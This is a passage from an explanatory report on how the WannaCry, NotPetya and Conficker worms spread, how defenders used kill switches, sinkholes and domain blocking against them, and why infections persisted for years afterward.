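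The National Audit Office says the kill switch limited the damage. It dates the activation to the evening, when people understood the switch, although Hutchins had registered the domain some hours earlier. By mid-September, health officials had identified another 21 trusts where systems had tried to contact the domain but no one had been locked out. The switch had probably made infections harmless at some of these trusts, but at others security staff may have been testing the address. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England thought this was because the worm had reached those regions earlier in the day, before the switch took effect.

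### Altered copies and attacks on the sinkhole

Hutchins warned on Saturday that somebody could remove the check and release the worm again. Altered copies appeared the next day. One, which Kaspersky first saw at about 2 am UTC on Sunday, contacted a domain that differed from the original by two letters. The security researcher msuiche registered that domain the same day and pointed it to the same sinkhole (*WannaCry new variants detected*, 2017). On Monday, Check Point Research announced that it had registered a third domain (*WannaCry*, 2017).

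Check Point's claim to have saved thousands of victims is doubtful. It saw one connection a second to its kill-switch domain, but some of these may have come from other researchers running the same sample. Kryptos Logic says the altered versions hardly spread at all, and Kaspersky had found only three victims of the first one.

Kryptos Logic also wondered why anyone would change the domain but keep the check. An attacker who wanted money or damage would have removed the check. The company concluded that whoever made the changes must have meant researchers to find the new domains.

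Another version of WannaCry had no working kill switch but did far less damage than the original. According to msuiche, it spread but could not encrypt files because part of the program was corrupted. Kaspersky did not see it spreading and suspected a bug.

Attacks on the sinkhole were more dangerous because they targeted the weak point of this defence. If the domain had stopped answering, every new copy of the original worm would again have spread and encrypted files. On Friday afternoon, a large botnet, a network of hijacked machines, was already using up nearly all the servers' bandwidth. Attackers then used another botnet, Mirai, to flood the servers with traffic, and more floods followed over the weekend. The servers stayed up, and Amazon and Cloudflare later gave the team free support. The attackers' identity is unknown.

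### Skill or luck

Most people who spoke about the outbreak credited luck with slowing it. Thompson told Congress that the infection rate had fallen "largely through good luck", and Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* calls the domain registration a lucky break. Kryptos Logic insists that it was no accident, because finding and registering such domains was Hutchins's job. A post on scrapbird's personal blog, *On why MalwareTech was the first to find the WannaCry killswitch* (2017), also presents the registration as a routine way to track malware.

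Hutchins's skill made the response faster, because he registered the domain before investigating it. If he had waited until he understood the code, he would have registered it more than three hours later. At one doubling an hour, the worm could have infected about ten times as many machines by then. Somebody else would probably have noticed the domain in the meantime, since it showed up as soon as anyone ran the worm, but even an hour's delay could have doubled the number of infected machines.

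But skill does not explain why registering the domain stopped the worm, since most sinkholes leave a worm free to spread. If WannaCry's domain had been an ordinary update channel, the same quick work would have let him map the outbreak but not stop it. Defenders would have had to rely on firewalls and patches, and by Sunday evening only 44 percent of English GP practices had installed the necessary patches.

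The defenders were also lucky that the people who altered the worm did it badly. The copies already released could not remove the check, however many of them quit. But a competent person could have released a working version without the check on Saturday morning, and Hutchins's domain would not have stopped it.

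## NotPetya: damage done within hours

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017 and used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. It infected tens of thousands of machines inside single companies within minutes, whereas WannaCry had taken hours to spread. Nobody could stop it by registering a domain, and the patch that would have kept WannaCry out was not enough to keep NotPetya out.

### An update that carried the worm

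Companies in Ukraine use a program called M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the government. Customers' machines periodically check for a new version and install it. One customer was the American drug company Merck, which later sued its insurers over the attack. The appeal ruling, *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. Ace American Insurance Company* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2023), quotes Merck's own investigation, which found that attackers had gained access to M.E.Doc's source code and update servers before 14 April. They put backdoors into the updates, which let them run code on customers' machines and collect information from them. The backdoors' traffic looked like routine update checks.

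Microsoft (2017) recorded the M.E.Doc updater starting the worm at about 10:30 GMT on 27 June. Gigamon's *NotPetya* (2017) reports that Ukraine's cyber police named the program as a possible source that day, while its makers "vehemently" denied it. Microsoft traced only a few infections directly to the updater, but Merck and the insurers' own consultant also concluded that the worm had come in that way.

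The attackers spread NotPetya through automatic software updates, so it started inside many organisations at once, behind their firewalls. Automatic updates are a good defence, but they install whatever the software maker's server sends. The worm largely avoided the slow start that had held back even Slammer.

The attackers had at least ten weeks to study their victims' networks through the backdoors. How much they learned is unknown. The defenders could not study the worm until it was spreading.

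### Why patched machines were not safe

A new copy of NotPetya collected passwords and other login credentials from the infected machine's memory and its store of saved logins, and could also use the connections of whoever was logged in. It then looked for other machines on the local network, copied itself to them by ordinary file sharing, and started the copies with standard remote administration tools. It could also attack unpatched machines with two exploits, EternalBlue and the related EternalRomance. Both came from the same leak, and the March patch had fixed the flaws they used.

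The patch could not stop a login with a valid password, because such a login exploits no flaw. Administrators often have accounts that work on every machine in a company. If an administrator had logged in to a machine that the worm later infected, the worm might find credentials there that worked on all the others. A single unpatched machine could therefore expose a network in which every other machine was patched.

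The security company NCC Group demonstrated this with a harmless replica of the worm, released on part of a client's network. Starting from one machine, the replica found three unpatched ones and took full control of them. Within ten minutes it had used stolen credentials to spread through the whole department. Two minutes later it infected the domain controller, the server that checks logins for a Windows network. This was a single test, reported by a company that sells such tests, but the sequence matches what the worm's code was written to do.

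How far NotPetya spread depended heavily on whose credentials it obtained. In laboratory tests at Microsoft, Gofman (2017) found that the worm used only one account besides that of the current session. With a clerk's account it might reach a few machines, but with an administrator's it might reach thousands.

NotPetya seldom left the networks where it started. Unlike WannaCry, it did not try random Internet addresses, and the Dutch security company Fox-IT saw it contact only internal machines. From most machines it searched nearby addresses, and from a domain controller it could also look up the addresses of machines on other parts of the company's network. The worm still reached 64 countries besides Ukraine, because an international company's network can connect a small office in Ukraine to its headquarters and factories. Victims in Russia included Rosneft, the country's largest oil producer,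 and the steelmaker Evraz.

### How fast it spread

| Network | Machines infected | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | about 10,000 | 90 seconds |
| Merck | about 20,000 | 5 minutes |
| Maersk | about 62,000 | 7 minutes |
| Laboratory, exploit only | 50 | 24 minutes |

The laboratory figure comes from Nguyen, Alain and colleagues, in *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?* They released NotPetya on a network of 50 virtual machines running Windows 7, where the credentials it collected did not give it access to any other machine. It scanned the addresses in order, at about three seconds each, then waited some five minutes before using the exploit. After that, it infected each machine in about five seconds. The first machine infected all the others before any of them had begun to attack, so the infection did not grow exponentially. WannaCry, which attacked while it was still scanning,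 infected the same network in only 14 minutes.

The exploit alone therefore cannot explain how fast the worm spread at Merck, where it reached thousands of machines before the laboratory copy would have finished checking its first hundred addresses. Stolen credentials are the likely reason. The worm reached 10,000 machines at Merck in a minute and a half. If it had started from one machine and doubled steadily, it would have doubled every seven seconds, slightly faster than Slammer. But the next doubling took three and a half minutes. This suggests that a few well-connected machines sent copies to thousands of others, and that the easy targets then ran out.

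A company network was also a much denser target than the Internet. A random Internet address had about one chance in 57,000 of belonging to a server that Slammer could infect. Inside a company, an administrator's login might work on nearly every Windows machine that responded.

All the company figures come from the victims. SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim* attributes the Merck numbers to Merck, and Maersk's come from a talk its technology chief gave two years after the attack. The worm erased the event logs on infected machines, so exact times would have been hard to establish. Even if the damage took several times longer than reported, people could not have organised a defence before most of it was done.

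### Little left to respond to

NotPetya's code was as fixed as that of the other worms. It chose among branches, for example by not using the exploits if it found either of two particular programs running. But it found the passwords it used during the attack, much as the Morris worm had guessed passwords. This was not run-time adaptation, since its developers had written the method beforehand, but it let the same program use different passwords on each network. Even defenders who understood the code perfectly would still have had to keep the worm from using those passwords, by changing them or by restricting what administrators' accounts could do.

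Each copy of NotPetya scheduled a restart of its machine at a random moment between 10 and 60 minutes after infection. Until then, it could keep spreading and encrypting files. After the restart, the screen showed a fake disk check and the machine was unusable. At Maersk, the worm ran out of machines to infect within seven minutes, before any of them was due to restart.

The destruction also meant that NotPetya did not need later revision. When a worm leaves infected machines running, attackers can send them commands and defenders can monitor them through a sinkhole, but the machines NotPetya damaged would not start.

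Victims paid thousands of dollars in ransom within hours, according to the New Jersey court, but CrowdStrike's *NotPetya Technical Analysis* warned that paying would not recover any files. The worm imitated ordinary ransomware and stored each machine's encryption key in a form that only the attackers could unlock. But it also tried to overwrite parts of the disk that a computer needs to start, and on machines running one particular program it wrecked the beginning of the disk, which no key could repair.

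### Maersk

A.P. Moller-Maersk, a Danish company that handles one in seven of the world's shipping containers, gave the fullest public account of any victim. The worm entered through Maersk's office in Odessa, Ukraine, where a server ran M.E.Doc. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*, Adam Banks says that the company had patched its machines against EternalBlue. But the day before the attack, a domain administrator had logged in to the server to inventory it for an upcoming move to the cloud. The worm stole that administrator's credential first, then infected 55,000 users' machines and 7,000 servers.

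Maersk's staff took hours to find out what was happening. Operators in Britain noticed that some parts of the business were not starting work and others were suddenly logging off. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, had them rule out public holidays and unusual weather, and then ordered the whole network shut down. That took six to eight hours, by his account in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. The magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview* puts the time needed to turn off every computer at more than two hours. At the Copenhagen office, only eight of 3,492 computers still worked.

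The worm destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications. These numbers are approximate. Banks's count of infected servers is higher than the total he gave in the same talk, and in 2025 he said the company had 16,500 servers. He also recalled that everyone had left the Copenhagen office by 11 am, an hour and a half before Microsoft saw the M.E.Doc updater start the worm.

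Maersk's domain controllers were the hardest loss to repair. They store the list of a company's users and machines and what each is allowed to do, and Maersk could not rebuild its Windows network in its old form without that list. The Cipher Brief reports that the worm ruined all but one of about 150 domain controllers, and that the company had no backup of them. The remaining one had been offline because of a power cut.

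Most accounts place that machine in Ghana, but BTW Media notes that this version comes from a journalist's reconstruction and that no official forensic report supports it. Banks says it was in Lagos, Nigeria, and so does Andy Powell, Maersk's chief information security officer, in Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. Lagos seems more likely, since both men are senior Maersk executives. A local administrator removed the hard drive, and the company's jet collected him and the drive. Banks thinks this saved up to four weeks.

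Microsoft broke the encryption, but only one device at a time, so Maersk chose to rebuild. Its technology staff of about 2,000 worked with 10,000 people from IBM and Deloitte. They had planned to send the new system to offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough. Backups of other data had survived, but their index was on an infected server.

How long the recovery took depends on what counts as recovered:

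| Stage | Time after the attack |
|---|---|
| Online bookings resumed | 3 days |
| Normal service for customers, as reported at the time | 6 days |
| Main systems running again, according to Powell | 9 days |
| 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers reinstalled, according to the chairman | 10 days |
| Business fully back online, according to Banks | 3 months |

The first two dates come from Fortune (2017). Maersk kept control of its ships throughout, and Banks says 95 percent of containers arrived on time. For four weeks, port authorities let the company move goods without customs clearance and file the paperwork later. He credits this to Maersk's openness about the attack.

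Banks guesses that the worm would have reached 400 to 500 machines if nobody at Maersk had held permanent administrator rights. He can't test that, but it fits the way the worm spread. The company has since removed most such rights and installed software that disconnects a suspicious machine before anyone checks with its owner. Zou and colleagues had proposed much the same sequence in 2003. When a related worm, Bad Rabbit, infected an employee's computer in Russia, it spread no further.

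### The cost and the culprits

The usual estimate of NotPetya's worldwide damage is $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to a journalist in 2018. The figure came without a published calculation, so outsiders cannot tell which losses it includes or how it treats sales that were delayed rather than lost.

Such choices make a large difference to the figures for individual victims. Published estimates of Maersk's loss start at $200 million to $300 million. In 2019 Banks cited $350 million in lost revenue, and in 2025 cited $700 million for the attack and the recovery, excluding lost revenue. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, though the claim may differ from its actual loss. Even the highest of these figures add up to $2.1 billion, about a fifth of the $10 billion total. The rest would have to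 come from thousands of other victims, most of whom have published no figures. A total in the billions is well supported, but $10 billion is a rough official estimate.

The number of machines infected is also uncertain. Microsoft counted more than 12,500 in Ukraine that "encountered the threat", presumably only those where its own security software detected it. Merck and Maersk together lost about seven times as many.

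In February 2018, the American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for the attack. Meyer (2018), in *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*, called this an unusual step. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the attack to the Russian military, as The Stack reports. The security consultancy Kroll concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia had very likely organised it. Kroll was working for Merck's insurers, who had an interest in that conclusion because their policies excluded hostile or warlike acts by governments.

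Merck and the insurers disputed who was responsible, and the courts did not decide. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover a cyberattack on a company that supplied accounting software, whoever had launched it. The ruling is therefore no evidence for or against Russia's involvement. The infection of Russian companies is not strong evidence against it either, since a worm that spread from Ukraine through corporate networks could easily have reached its authors' own country.

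### A file on every machine

Microsoft sent new signatures to its antivirus software on the day of the attack and urged customers to install the March patch. For those who could not, it suggested blocking the two ports that the worm used, or turning off file sharing and remote administration. Companies depended on these ports for their daily work, unlike the port Slammer used, and Microsoft recommended the measures only for a very short time.

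Amit Serper, a researcher at the security company Cybereason, found a simpler defence the same day. When NotPetya started, it checked the Windows folder for a file with its own name, presumably to avoid infecting a machine twice, and quit if it found one. Anyone could protect a machine by creating an empty, read-only file called "perfc" in that folder. Purdue had used an empty directory to exploit a similar oversight in the Morris worm in 1988.

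Cybereason (2017) announced the discovery as a "killswitch". Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston security researcher discovers 'vaccine' for Petya ransomware* reports that Serper himself described it that day as a temporary workaround, different from what had stopped WannaCry. SC Media quotes Hutchins as calling such claims "nothing more than PR", because a true kill switch has to work remotely.

The file counts as a kill switch under this report's definition, because the worm's own code checked for it and stopped if it was there. Every new copy of WannaCry checked the same domain, so a single registration stopped all new copies that could reach it, including those on machines whose owners had never heard of the worm. Each copy of NotPetya checked the disk of the machine it was on, so Maersk would have needed to put the file on some 62,000 machines before the worm arrived.

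A company could have created the files centrally, and Lawrence Abrams of the website Bleeping Computer wrote a small program that made one automatically. But the company's administrators would have had to know about the worm while their network still worked. Protecting only some machines would also have helped the rest less than it does against a worm that scans at random, because one copy of NotPetya with an administrator's credentials could directly attack every machine it could find.

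The file was most useful to organisations that the worm had not yet reached, and there were probably few of them by then. Fox News reported that the attack already seemed to be slowing on the Tuesday it began. NotPetya could not search the wider Internet for new networks, so in many places it stopped once it had infected everything within reach.

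## Conficker: when the authors revised the code

NotPetya did its damage within hours, and its authors never had to change it. Conficker's authors released five versions in 137 days, between November 2008 and April 2009, and made several of the changes in response to what defenders had just done.

The fullest account of this contest is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. It draws on interviews with 15 members of the Conficker Working Group, the coalition of companies and volunteers that fought the worm. Microsoft and the Working Group lettered the later versions differently, so "Conficker C" can mean either of two programs. This section uses the Working Group's letters.

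| Working Group's name | Microsoft's name | First seen | Days since the previous version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 21 November 2008 | – | First release |
| B | B | 29 December 2008 | 38 | Also spread through weak passwords and USB drives |
| B++ | C | 16 or 20 February 2009 | 49 or 53 | Could receive updates without a domain |
| C | D | 4 March 2009 | 16 or 12 | 50,000 domain names a day; infected machines shared updates |
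| E | E | 7 or 8 April 2009 | 34 or 35 | Installed spam software and fake antivirus software |

Some accounts date version C to late February. They have probably confused it with B++, which Microsoft was calling C at the time.

### The first two versions

Version A appeared 29 days after Microsoft published the patch for the flaw it used. In *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, Aben (2009) examined traffic to a large block of almost unused addresses and tentatively placed the first scan at 01:44 UTC on 21 November. About 16 hours later, nearly 115,000 addresses sent scans in a single hour, compared with at most about 3,200 before the outbreak. Slammer, by contrast, had infected most of its targets in ten minutes.

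Like Slammer, Conficker had a faulty random-number generator. Two of the 32 bits in the addresses it picked never changed, so its random scans could reach only a quarter of the Internet. It also scanned the local network and addresses near those of machines it had already infected, which helped it spread inside companies.

Version A relied on a file from an outside website to match Internet addresses to countries. The file was soon moved, and Symantec thought this might have slowed the worm. Version B, released 38 days after A, carried its own copy of the file.

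B could also guess weak passwords on shared folders and copy itself to USB drives. The drives carried it to machines it could not have reached over the network, and reinfected some that people had just cleaned. B also switched off a list of antivirus products, avoided researchers' addresses, and resisted the tools analysts use to step through a program. The authors removed a check that had kept A off machines with Ukrainian keyboards. That check had made some analysts suspect that the authors had ties to Ukraine.

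### A list that both sides could compute

Conficker produced its daily list of domain names with a *domain generation algorithm*, which turns the date into random-looking names. Earlier attackers had mostly relied on a few dozen fixed names, which defenders could find in a captured copy of the malware and have blocked.

Versions A and B each produced 250 domain names a day, and an infected machine looked them up every two or three hours. If a name led to a server with a file on it, the machine downloaded the file, checked its cryptographic signature and ran it. If somebody shut down that server, the authors could use a name from the next day's list.

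Conficker was not the first worm to generate its own domain names. A column in Communications of the ACM names Bobax, Kraken and Torpig as other malicious programs that did so.

The list of domain names depended only on the date and on fixed code. Analysts easily extracted the calculation from captured copies and could then compute the names for any future day. That let them register a name before the authors did and point it at a sinkhole.

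The security company FireEye had tried this in November 2008 against Srizbi, a large network of hijacked machines that sent spam. It held the domains for about two weeks but could not afford to continue, and the former controllers regained the machines.

### Enlisting the registries

Researchers at first bought Conficker's domain names one at a time. Versions A and B together generated 500 a day. *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*, Microsoft's account republished on CircleID, estimates that registering all of them commercially would have cost thousands of dollars a day indefinitely.

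A *registry*, the organisation that runs a top-level domain such as .com, can block a domain name. Three companies, Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, managed all five top-level domains that version A used. Version B added .cn, .ws and .cc, but the defenders still needed agreements with only a handful of organisations.

They set up a mailing list of nine people on 28 January 2009. At a meeting in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February, security researchers and registry staff planned the blocking with ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN agreed to waive its registration fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. The Chinese registry soon agreed to block the .cn names.

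Six sinkholes received the traffic, and the group kept the data at Georgia Tech because competing companies would accept a university as neutral. Some Internet providers used the records to identify infected customers. The algorithm sometimes produced the address of a real website, so defenders also had to investigate names that already had owners. Southwest Airlines owned one that infected machines were due to contact on 13 March, and redirected it to a sinkhole to protect its site from the traffic.

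Microsoft announced the Working Group on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the authors' arrest. By then the group had secured every name for the next ten days, but the authors had registered some names for earlier dates before the group could. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) describes a second defence, in which the security company Kaspersky computed a year's worth of names with OpenDNS, a service that translates domain names for its users. OpenDNS directed all those names to the sinkholes, so its users' machines could not reach the authors even through names the authors had registered.

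Conficker B++ appeared four or eight days after the announcement. About 86 percent of its code resembled Conficker B's, but it could accept new code without looking up a domain. The worm's authors may have started work on it before the announcement, because a news report on 6 February had already described plans to register the domain names in advance.

### Fifty thousand names a day

Version C followed on 4 March, 20 days after the announcement. SRI, a research institute in California, had published Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran's *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (2009) a month earlier. Their next report, *Conficker C Analysis* (2009), estimated that as little as 15 percent of B's code was unchanged.

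The new algorithm generated 50,000 names a day under 110 top-level domains, most of them country codes. Each infected machine chose 500 of those names at random and tried them once. The next table compares the costs, using an illustrative price of $10 per name.

| | Version A or B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Names generated each day | 250 | 50,000 |
| Top-level domains | 5 or 8 | 110 |
| Cost of buying every name | $2,500 a day | $500,000 a day |
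| Cost to the authors of one name | $10 | $10 |
| Machines that one name could reach in a day | All that were online | About 1% |

At these prices, buying all of C's domain names would have cost more than $180 million a year. Most registries and registrars did not charge the Working Group, so it did not have to pay this. Its main burden was persuading more than a hundred organisations to block a new list every day and checking that they had.

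The defenders had to block every domain name on the worm's daily list, because the authors needed only one to reach infected machines. Suppose that the defenders missed one name in 10,000. Against version B, they would miss a name on about one day in 40, and the authors could use it to reach every B machine that was online. Against version C, they would miss about five names every day, but each machine would have only a 5 percent chance of trying one of them. The average machine would be only about twice as exposed each day, even though the list was 200 times as long.

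That calculation doesn't account for registering names over many days. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) estimates that the worm's authors could directly reach a third of the machines within a month by registering one name a day. If each machine chose its names independently every day, the figure would be about 26 percent, because the authors would reach some machines more than once. Symantec suggests that they limited the lookups to protect their own server, which several million machines could have overwhelmed by requesting updates at once.

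Version C also made sinkholes less informative. If several domain names led to the same IP address, an infected machine contacted that address only once. It ignored addresses on a built-in blacklist and domain names that led to more than one address.

Other changes protected the worm on the infected machine. Once a second, it looked for 23 security and repair tools and shut down any that were running. It blocked the websites of antivirus companies and deleted the restore points that let users return Windows to an earlier state. It also repaired the flaw Conficker had used to enter, but left a way in for code from its authors.

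Conficker's authors also followed academic research. Version B used MD6, a method for computing a digital fingerprint of a file, weeks after Ronald Rivest's group at MIT had published it. The group's program contained a buffer overflow, which version B copied. Porras and colleagues found that nobody could have used the flaw to take over infected machines, but Conficker's authors still fixed it in version C, with the same correction Rivest's group had made.

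### Four weeks to find 110 registries

Version C was due to start using its new list on 1 April. Analysts found the date in the code, which gave the Working Group about four weeks to prepare. Piscitello considers it a mistake to have put the date where defenders could read it.

ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all the country registries. Some of its contact details were out of date. Some registries wanted a court order before they would block a name, others worried about breaking national law, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. According to Microsoft, all 110 top-level domains were cooperating by 1 April, but the Rendon Group reports that the vast majority cooperated.

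Until then, the authors could still use the older lists to upgrade machines to version C. On 10 and 17 March, the Working Group mistakenly left some names unregistered, and more machines received the upgrade. The Rendon Group counts two such names in one passage and three in another, and calls these the only known mistakes. But Porras and colleagues believe that the first upgrades, on 4 or 5 March, also came through domains, which would mean there was at least one earlier gap. By the end, nearly a million machines had moved to version C.

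News media had treated 1 April as a possible disaster, although the Working Group had told reporters that it expected no major event. That day, infected machines began looking for the new names and found no update. The registry operator Afilias eventually blocked some 300,000 names, according to InternetNews.com's *Conficker's Real Lesson*.

### An update that needed no domain

A week later, the authors updated the infected machines by another route. Version C included a *peer-to-peer* system, which let infected machines exchange files without a central server. Each machine listened for others and searched for them by trying addresses, so the code did not need to contain a list of peers that defenders could have found.

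When an infected machine received a new file from the authors, it checked the file's signature and then announced the file to other infected machines. Those machines could download the file, check it in the same way and offer it to still more, so the authors needed to place an update on only a few machines. Symantec had warned in March that even the 1 percent of machines reached through one domain could supply many of the rest.

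No registry could block these exchanges. Defenders could look for the traffic on their own networks, and SRI released tools for this, but someone had to run them on each network.

Version E arrived through this system on 7 or 8 April, 34 or 35 days after C. It installed Waledac, a program for sending spam, and SpyProtect 2009, which was designed to frighten people into paying for fake antivirus software. E also resumed spreading through the original Windows flaw. C probably did not spread this way, since most accounts describe it as an upgrade for machines already infected. E was due to delete itself on 3 May and leave C in place.

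Waledac already existed as a separate program, so the authors may have rented out access to the machines they had infected. Waledac was installed only temporarily, which fits that explanation, but nobody has established what arrangement they had.

Some members of the Working Group think the 50,000 names were a decoy, meant to exhaust defenders while the authors relied on the peer-to-peer system. The authors did use that system in April, which is consistent with this theory, but they would have done the same if they had planned to use the domains and found them blocked.

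### Counting the infected

Estimates of Conficker's size range from a few million machines to 15 million.

| Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2008 | 1 to 1.5 million | Computers with version A, according to SRI |
| 25 January 2009 | 1.51 million | Addresses recorded by a sinkhole |
| Peak | 15 million | Machines, according to F-Secure |
| April 2009 | More than 1 million | Addresses with version C |
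| July 2009 | 5 to 5.5 million | Addresses with A or B in a daily census |
| 28 October 2009 | More than 7 million | Addresses with A, B or C |
| A year after release | 5 to 13 million | Computers with A or B, at about 6 million addresses |

The October figure comes from the Working Group by way of eWeek. Most of the others come from the Rendon Group.

As the last row of the table shows, a count of addresses is an unreliable measure of how many machines Conficker infected. Some machines shared an address and others changed theirs, as with Code Red and WannaCry, so the count could be too low or too high.

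Different methods also detect different machines. For 25 January, Aben compared the sinkhole's 1.51 million addresses with 1.27 million that had scanned the block of unused addresses. Only 580,722 appeared in both lists. Firewalls could hide a machine's scans, and an organisation's web proxy could hide a machine's attempts to fetch an update. Some of the scans came from other malicious programs.

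Ecologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate animal populations. The monitors detected about 38 percent of the addresses known from the sinkhole. If they detected the same share of all infected addresses, the total was about 3.3 million. This estimate is rough, because neither list was a random sample and both contained false entries, but it supports Aben's suspicion that many infected machines appeared on neither list.

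### Contained, but not removed

The Working Group's members saw their main success as keeping the worm's authors from regaining control of the machines. All but one of those interviewed called the effort to contain the worm at least a qualified success. They were much harsher about the effort to clean infected computers, which some called an "absolute failure" and others thought had never been a realistic goal. iTnews' *Conficker claims five million computers* reports that Rodney Joffe, who led the group, admitted in August 2009 that it had not found a way "to take control back".

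These opinions come from people judging their own work, who also reviewed a draft of the Rendon Group's report. The claim of containment holds only for versions A and B. In April, the authors installed what they wanted on up to a million machines infected with version C, despite the blocked domains.

There is good evidence that blocking held the authors back in March. When the group left domain names open, more machines received version C, so the authors were evidently trying to upgrade machines and could do so when they found an open name. Several million other machines stayed on the older versions.

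It is harder to say what would have happened later. The authors released no new version after E, and the Rendon Group found no sign that they tried to send further instructions. Members of the Conficker Working Group doubted that their defence would have stopped a determined opponent, who would eventually have found a mistake. Publicity may have scared the authors off, or they may have wanted only the ordinary criminal income that version E could bring. If they wanted only the income, the attack on the Internet's infrastructure that some researchers feared was never coming.

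Communications of the ACM left open whether the alarm had been hype, noting that other infections of millions of machines had received little attention. Conficker also took people away from work on other threats. One member thought Zeus, a program that earned criminals large profits, had grown so big partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

In slides from June 2009, Piscitello concluded that the response had forced the authors out of their comfort zone "but not out of business". He also thought the contest was less of a burden on them than on the defenders. They could finish a new version and leave it to run, while the Working Group had to block the names every day for as long as infected machines remained. By the summer its members were tired, and some registries were asking how long they would have to continue.

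### Fixed copies and authors who learned

Porras and colleagues describe Conficker as one of a new breed of "self-updating worms". The name can mislead, because no copy of the worm ever devised an improvement. All the new methods came from people who had seen what the defenders were doing.

A defender who fully understood version A knew when and where it would look for new code, but not what that code would do. Each running copy was predictable, but the copies and their authors together were a different opponent, one that could respond to a new defence within weeks.

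Conficker's authors could adapt the worm only on machines that their updates reached. In April 2009, sinkholes recorded about a million addresses with version C, while in July there were still more than five million with A or B. If those figures are roughly comparable, only about one infected machine in six had received code that reflected what the authors learned in February. Most of the others still ran code from 2008. By blocking the update channel, the defenders had largely cut the authors off from the machines they had already infected.

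Authors can also revise a worm by releasing a new version from scratch, as happened with the Shai-Hulud worm in 2025. It spread through npm, a public collection of software packages for JavaScript programmers. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access tokens and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it added itself to the developer's packages. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 compromised packages in the September wave. npm removed infected packages, and its owner, GitHub, announced stricter publishing rules.

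A revised version appeared about ten weeks later, in November, before all of the new rules had taken effect. It ran before a package was installed, rather than afterwards as the September version had, so it could act even if the installation failed. It could infect up to 100 of a developer's packages, compared with 20 before. A copy that found no usable GitHub token could search GitHub for tokens stolen from other victims, and a copy that could neither spread nor send out data tried to delete the user's files. The new version also set up infected machines to accept commands through GitHub.

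The same people may not have written both versions. Whoever made the changes did not need to reach any machine infected in September, because the new version could infect its own victims. Defenders could not have prevented this by blocking an update channel. They had a better chance of closing the new version's command channel than Conficker's opponents had of closing Conficker's, because the new channel ran through a single company that could delete the accounts and pages involved.

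## Why infections outlast the response

Conficker's authors sent out their last known update in April 2009. By then, analysts understood the worm well, and Microsoft had been offering a patch for more than five months. But the number of infected machines kept rising until around the end of 2010, and about 200 addresses in Hong Kong alone were still sending the worm's traffic in 2024.

When people call a worm "stopped", they may mean that it no longer infects new machines, that its authors can no longer control it, or that no infected machines remain. One can be true without the others. Slammer's author had no control over it after release, yet it was still active nine years later. WannaCry's kill switch kept most new copies from spreading but did not remove the worm from machines that already had it. Blocking domains cut Conficker's authors off from most infected machines in early 2009, but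 the worm kept infecting new machines for nearly two more years.

### Why owners leave a worm in place

A filter or a kill switch can protect many machines at once, but somebody has to clean each infected machine separately, and some machines have nobody to do it. Willison's *SQL slammer analysed* (2003) reports Robert Graham's finding that most Slammer infections were in MSDE, the bundled database engine, which owners were much less likely to patch than a full database server.

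Other machines have an owner who can't patch them. The maker of a hospital scanner may no longer support its software, or may forbid customers to change it, so the hospital can only isolate the machine.

Companies also bring old flaws back when they reinstall a computer from a stored copy of its disk. If they made the copy before October 2008, the restored machine lacks the patch for the flaw Conficker exploits, and another computer on the network may infect it before it downloads any updates.

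Many owners of infected machines never notice anything wrong. By 2019 the security company Sophos had found 12,480 variants of WannaCry, according to the news site Rappler, and all 2,700 that it examined could bypass the kill switch. Hutchins wrote that year that amateurs' edits had broken the ransom component. A victim who sees a ransom note has to act, but a copy that only spreads can stay on a machine for years. Owners had removed the copies that did visible damage and left the others, so the remaining copies were hard to notice even though WannaCry had not learned to hide.

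### Six years of sinkhole records

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured how quickly people cleaned up Conficker in 62 countries, using the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014. The worm's creators had abandoned it early, so the later decline in infections mostly reflects what computer owners and Internet providers did.

The sinkhole recorded IP addresses, which providers assign in different ways. A Dutch customer might keep one address for months, while a German customer usually got a new one every day, so one German machine could look like seven over a week. The researchers avoided most of this overcounting by counting the addresses seen in an average hour. That method misses every machine that is switched off, but this hardly affects an estimate of how fast the total falls.

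They then fitted a curve in two parts to each country's figures:

bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))) before the peak

bots(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − tP)) after the peak

The first part of the model is the logistic curve that also describes Slammer's early spread, with growth rate r, ceiling K and midpoint t0. In the second part, the number of infected machines falls by a constant percentage each week from its peak H, reached at time tP. The researchers also tried the standard epidemic model, but in that model a cleaned machine cannot catch the worm again, and some companies had serious trouble with reinfection.

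In the median country, the decay rate γ was 0.009 a week, so the number of infected machines fell by 37 percent a year and halved about every 18 months. The number fell by about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 percent in the fastest.

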